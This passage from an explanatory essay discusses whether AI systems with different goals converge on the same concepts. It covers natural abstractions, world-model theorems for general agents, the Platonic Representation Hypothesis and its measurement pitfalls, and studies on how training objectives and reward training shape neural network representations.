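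Martín Soto, who also works on AI alignment, objected that pressure is useful only for predicting some things. Somebody who cared where one particular molecule was would learn nothing from the pressure, just as the watering robot learned nothing from the weeds. Wentworth replied that observers can't freely choose what to track. Collisions magnify tiny measurement errors, so nobody with realistic instruments could predict that molecule's later position better than they could from pressure, volume and temperature. Soto answered that the summary then depends on how precise the observer's senses are, and Wentworth agreed.

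Wentworth expects capable learners to overcome the limits of their senses. People can't see infrared light, yet they found the concept useful and built cameras to detect it. He also thinks some goals reward general ability. In a board game whose players learn how to win only near the end, each player should first gather resources and information that would help with most possible goals, so players with different goals will need similar concepts. Soto finds this plausible but thinks researchers have to measure how much the concepts converge.

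Alfred Harwood's broader objection in *Abstractions are not Natural* is that when two systems share concepts, it is mainly because the systems themselves are alike. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept of blue, and a tarantula that attended lectures on Bulgarian history wouldn't have the concept of Bulgaria. He thinks that even systems with the same senses, surroundings and memory will form different concepts if their goals differ.

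Harwood's example is a game on a six-by-six board of black and white pixels. A player moves a cursor around the board and can flip the pixel under it. Player A scores for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. Player B scores for white pixels around the rim and black ones in the four-by-four square in the middle. If their programs could be any length, both players could list what to do at each pixel, but if the programs have to be short, he expects A to form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and B to form "rim" and "middle". These groupings are as unrelated as weeds and water in the garden. Each half has 10 rim pixels out of 18, so knowing which half a pixel is in doesn't help predict whether it is on the rim.

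This is a thought experiment, but a real one would very likely turn out the same way. Both players would still need "black", "white" and the cursor's row, and B would also need its column. They would build different concepts from common parts, and someone who expected to play both games would benefit from tracking rows and columns.

Wentworth replied that it would count against his hypothesis if systems with different goals failed to converge, provided that their goals required general ability and the systems had acquired it. The pixel game requires very little general ability. He expects weaker or more specialised systems to use only some of the natural abstractions, so their concepts would overlap less. A system could in principle manage without these abstractions, but he thinks it would need vastly more data or computing power.

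This reply makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since its defenders can blame any difference on a lack of ability. But Wentworth makes one prediction that also applies to weak systems. He thinks natural abstractions form a discrete set, so a weak system should have some of them and lack others. Researchers should not find a continuous range of slightly different concepts.

One reader of Harwood's article pointed out that the two players would also converge if they shared a board. Each would have to predict the other's moves, so A would need the concept of a rim. Similarly, the alien botanist would need the concept of a weed if she had to predict what gardeners would do. In both cases the learners converge in a sense, but the concept still started from somebody's goal.

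### What a competent agent has to know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have learned to predict its surroundings. This gives some support to Wentworth's claim about general ability.

The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states, where the agent always sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other. The agent has at least two actions, and the probabilities of moving between states under each action never change. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one place and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent, so δ limits how far it can fall short.

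We can then work out what the agent knows from its choices. Suppose that pressing a button lights a lamp with probability p. We give the agent a goal that it can reach in two ways. It can turn left and then press the button 50 times with the lamp lighting at most k times, or it can turn right and have the lamp light more than k times. A perfect agent turns towards the likelier outcome. If it turns right for every k up to 34 and left from 35 onwards, p must be close to 0.7. Repeating this for every action and state gives a complete model of the world, with an error of at most

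√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

With p at 0.7 and δ at 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals of up to 101 steps and about 0.007 for goals of up to 10,001 steps. The agent may still have learned very little about rare events. For something that happens once in a thousand tries, the error limit at 101 steps is about 0.005, five times the event's probability.

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent needs no such model if its goals concern only the immediate result of its next action. They tested their method on agents in a random world of 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not cover them, but the method still recovered fairly accurate models. The models improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

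Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the state, and shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that the agent performs well on average. It also shows that when tasks come in separate blocks, a competent agent has to keep its information in separate modules. So an agent's tasks can affect how it organises its knowledge, even if competent agents end up knowing similar things.

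These theorems support the feature-first view in the same way as Grimm and colleagues' result that adding purposes left fewer usable models. Two agents that are each good at many goals must both know how their world works, even if their favourite goals differ. But Richens and colleagues' theorem takes the states as given. The goals are already defined in terms of the lamp and whether it is lit, so the agents can't disagree about whether there is such a thing as a lamp. Richens and colleagues also point out that their theorem establishes only that the agent's behaviour contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. An agent could contain all the right probabilities without grouping anything as people do.

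### Measuring whether networks agree

Researchers can also compare the groupings of real networks directly. One common method gives two networks the same items and checks whether they place the same ones close together. For each item, the researchers find its k nearest neighbours in each network and calculate

score = (neighbours that both networks share) / k

If k is 3, and the nearest neighbours of "robin" are sparrow, wren and thrush in one network but sparrow, thrush and penguin in the other, the score for "robin" is 2/3. The average over all items is 1 if the networks agree completely. With ten neighbours and 1,024 items, it would be about 0.01 if the networks were unrelated.

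*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) used this method to compare 78 vision models with different designs, objectives and training data. The models that did well on the most tasks also had the most similar representations. The researchers then compared language models with vision models, using 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions, and found that better language models had representations more like those of vision models. They proposed that networks are converging on one statistical model of reality, and named the idea after Plato, who thought that what we perceive is a shadow of something more real.

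Their main explanation, which is close to the lesson of the two robots, is that few representations are good for many tasks at once, so fewer representations will work for a model that can do more tasks. They add that larger networks are better at finding the best representation, and that training tends to favour simple solutions.

They also prove a result about an idealised learner that tries to tell whether two observations occurred close together. It ends up treating two things as similar according to

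similarity of a and b = log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))] + a constant

where P(a, b) is how often they occur together. If red and orange occur together four times as often as chance would predict, the logarithm is 2. This doesn't depend on whether the learner sees pictures or words, as long as both carry the same information about events. Colours seem to fit. Huh and colleagues found much the same arrangement of colours in the statistics of pixels, the statistics of text and people's judgements of which colours look alike.

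But captions rarely contain everything in a picture. The proof also covers only learners with the same kind of objective, so it can't show that learners with different goals converge. Huh and colleagues accept that systems built for a narrow purpose might not converge. They also leave open how to interpret their best score for language and vision models, which was only 0.16.

### How the measure can mislead

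Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some measures of similarity rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. Networks that use more numbers to represent each item produce more accidental matches. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Networks with 24 and 32 layers have 768 possible pairs, so one pair will look similar by luck alone.

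To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, then recalculated the scores. They repeated this many times and set a threshold that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. If the threshold is 0.3 and the real score is 0.4, the corrected score is (0.4 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3), or about 0.14.

One popular measure, CKA, compares the whole arrangement of items, not just near neighbours. The correlation between its scores and how good the language models were fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. The correlation for measures of shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are becoming more alike in which things they place close together, but not in the distances between them.

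*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports another problem with CKA. Untrained language models with random weights scored 0.864 for similarity to each other, while trained models scored 0.612. A high score can therefore come from the networks' shared design.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found that counting neighbours can overstate agreement when the collection is small. Among only 1,024 items, a picture of a car may have few other vehicles near it, so two networks can pick the same neighbours because there are few alternatives. With millions of items, a vision model might place the car next to one photographed from the same angle, while a language model places its caption next to that of another car of the same make. When they increased the collection to 15 million items, the score for a language model and a vision model fell from 0.135 to 0.008.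 Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62.

The agreement did not fall when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. So the two kinds of model share broad categories, such as cars, but arrange the members of a category differently. Longer captions increased agreement slightly, but only up to about 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer agree more with vision models as they improve on reasoning tests. The same was true of models trained only to predict text, so later training with rewards or instructions does not explain it.

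Results also depend on the test items. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) describes a way to choose pictures that raises or lowers the measured agreement between vision and language models. Even a reliable high score wouldn't prove that two networks represent the same things. Landau and Keren suggest that larger networks may just have room for more of the same accidental correlations, and that researchers should examine what each network uses its states for. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers still don't agree on what the networks are supposed to be converging towards.

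The evidence supports a fairly modest conclusion. Very different networks learn similar broad categories, which fits Rosch's idea that some clusters are hard to miss. But a language model and a vision model differ in both their data and their objectives, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the world from the effect of the goal.

### Same data, different objectives

Researchers can separate the effects of goals from those of data by training networks on the same data with different objectives. In 2021 Yamini Bansal, Preetum Nakkiran and Boaz Barak compared vision networks by "stitching" them, joining the early layers of one to the later layers of another through a simple adapter. Self-supervised networks and networks trained on labels worked well together. This suggests that both kinds of training produced similar early layers, though it strictly shows only that the early layers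 provided the information the later layers needed.

Tom Grigg and colleagues, also in 2021, compared the same two kinds of training using one set of pictures and one network design. The networks' middle layers were similar, but their last few layers quickly diverged to suit their objectives. The data therefore mattered more here if concepts are in the middle layers, while the objective mattered more if they are in the last layers, which determine the answer.

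A 2020 study by Katherine Hermann and Andrew Lampinen supports the goal-first view more clearly. They trained networks on images that varied in shape, colour and texture, and changed only which feature the network had to report. Training strengthened the required feature and partly suppressed the others. Networks trained on different tasks resembled each other less than they resembled an untrained network.

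Their result also qualifies the lesson of the two robots. Shape and colour are easy to store together, so the networks probably didn't suppress one of them for lack of capacity. Blackwell's theorem implies that a learner with spare capacity loses nothing by keeping extra information, but not that it will keep it, and nothing in these networks' training rewarded them for doing so.

The studies' results probably differ because some objectives require a network to learn more about a picture than others. Self-supervised learning and labelling many kinds of object both require it to detect many features, whereas reporting the picture's colour requires very few. Huh and colleagues saw a possible sign of the same effect in CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Its representations were less similar to those of language models after engineers retrained it to sort photographs into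 a fixed list of categories.

Researchers who varied both the data and the objective have reached different conclusions about which matters more. Colin Conwell and colleagues (2022) compared many vision models with scans of people's brains. They found that, with other things equal, changing the training pictures made the most difference to how well a model matched the brain, while changing the objective or the design made little. Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues (2023) found that the data and the objective affected how well models matched people's judgements of which things are alike much more than size or design did. Laure Ciernik and colleagues (2025) found that the objective was the most important factor in whether models that agree on one set of pictures also agree on others.

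These studies measured different things, so they don't contradict each other. But there is no obvious way to tell when a change of data is as large as a change of objective. Replacing one collection of holiday photographs with another is a small change, and replacing it with X-rays is a big one. Johannes Mehrer and colleagues also found in 2020 that networks can differ considerably when only their random starting weights differ, so networks trained for different goals must differ by more than this to show that the goals had an effect.

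### Adding rewards to a language model

Language models allow another comparison because they learn to predict text before they are trained with rewards. If goals reshape concepts, reward training should change the models internally.

Maggie Huan and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of the model Qwen3-14B to imitate worked solutions to mathematics problems, and rewarded another copy for correct answers. The rewarded copy's internal states on other kinds of text changed much less than the imitating copy's. Sagnik Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) compared ten language models before and after reward training and found that only 5% to 30% of their weights had changed. This figure probably understates the change, because computers round the weights they store, which erases very small adjustments.

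In 2024, Andrew Lee and colleagues studied what happens to a concept that training discourages. They trained a small model, GPT-2 medium, to prefer harmless text to toxic text, using a method closely related to reward training. The parts of the model that produced toxic text remained almost unchanged. The model had learned not to activate them, and the researchers could easily restore the toxic behaviour.

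Such training may also add concepts. Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared a text predictor with the chatbot its developers made from it. They found features that seemed to exist only in the chatbot, including some for false information and for personal questions. These features are more useful in a chatbot than in a program that continues any text it is given. But developers use both examples and rewards to make a chatbot, so the rewards may not have produced these features.

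In these studies, most of the concepts came from predicting text, and later training mainly affected how the models used them. Similarly, the landscapers sorted trees by purpose but kept their biological categories. The studies are weaker evidence about the effect of reward itself, because a model trained on millions of pages about arithmetic or toxic language has probably already learned those concepts. A model trained with rewards from the start would have to form its own concepts during that training.
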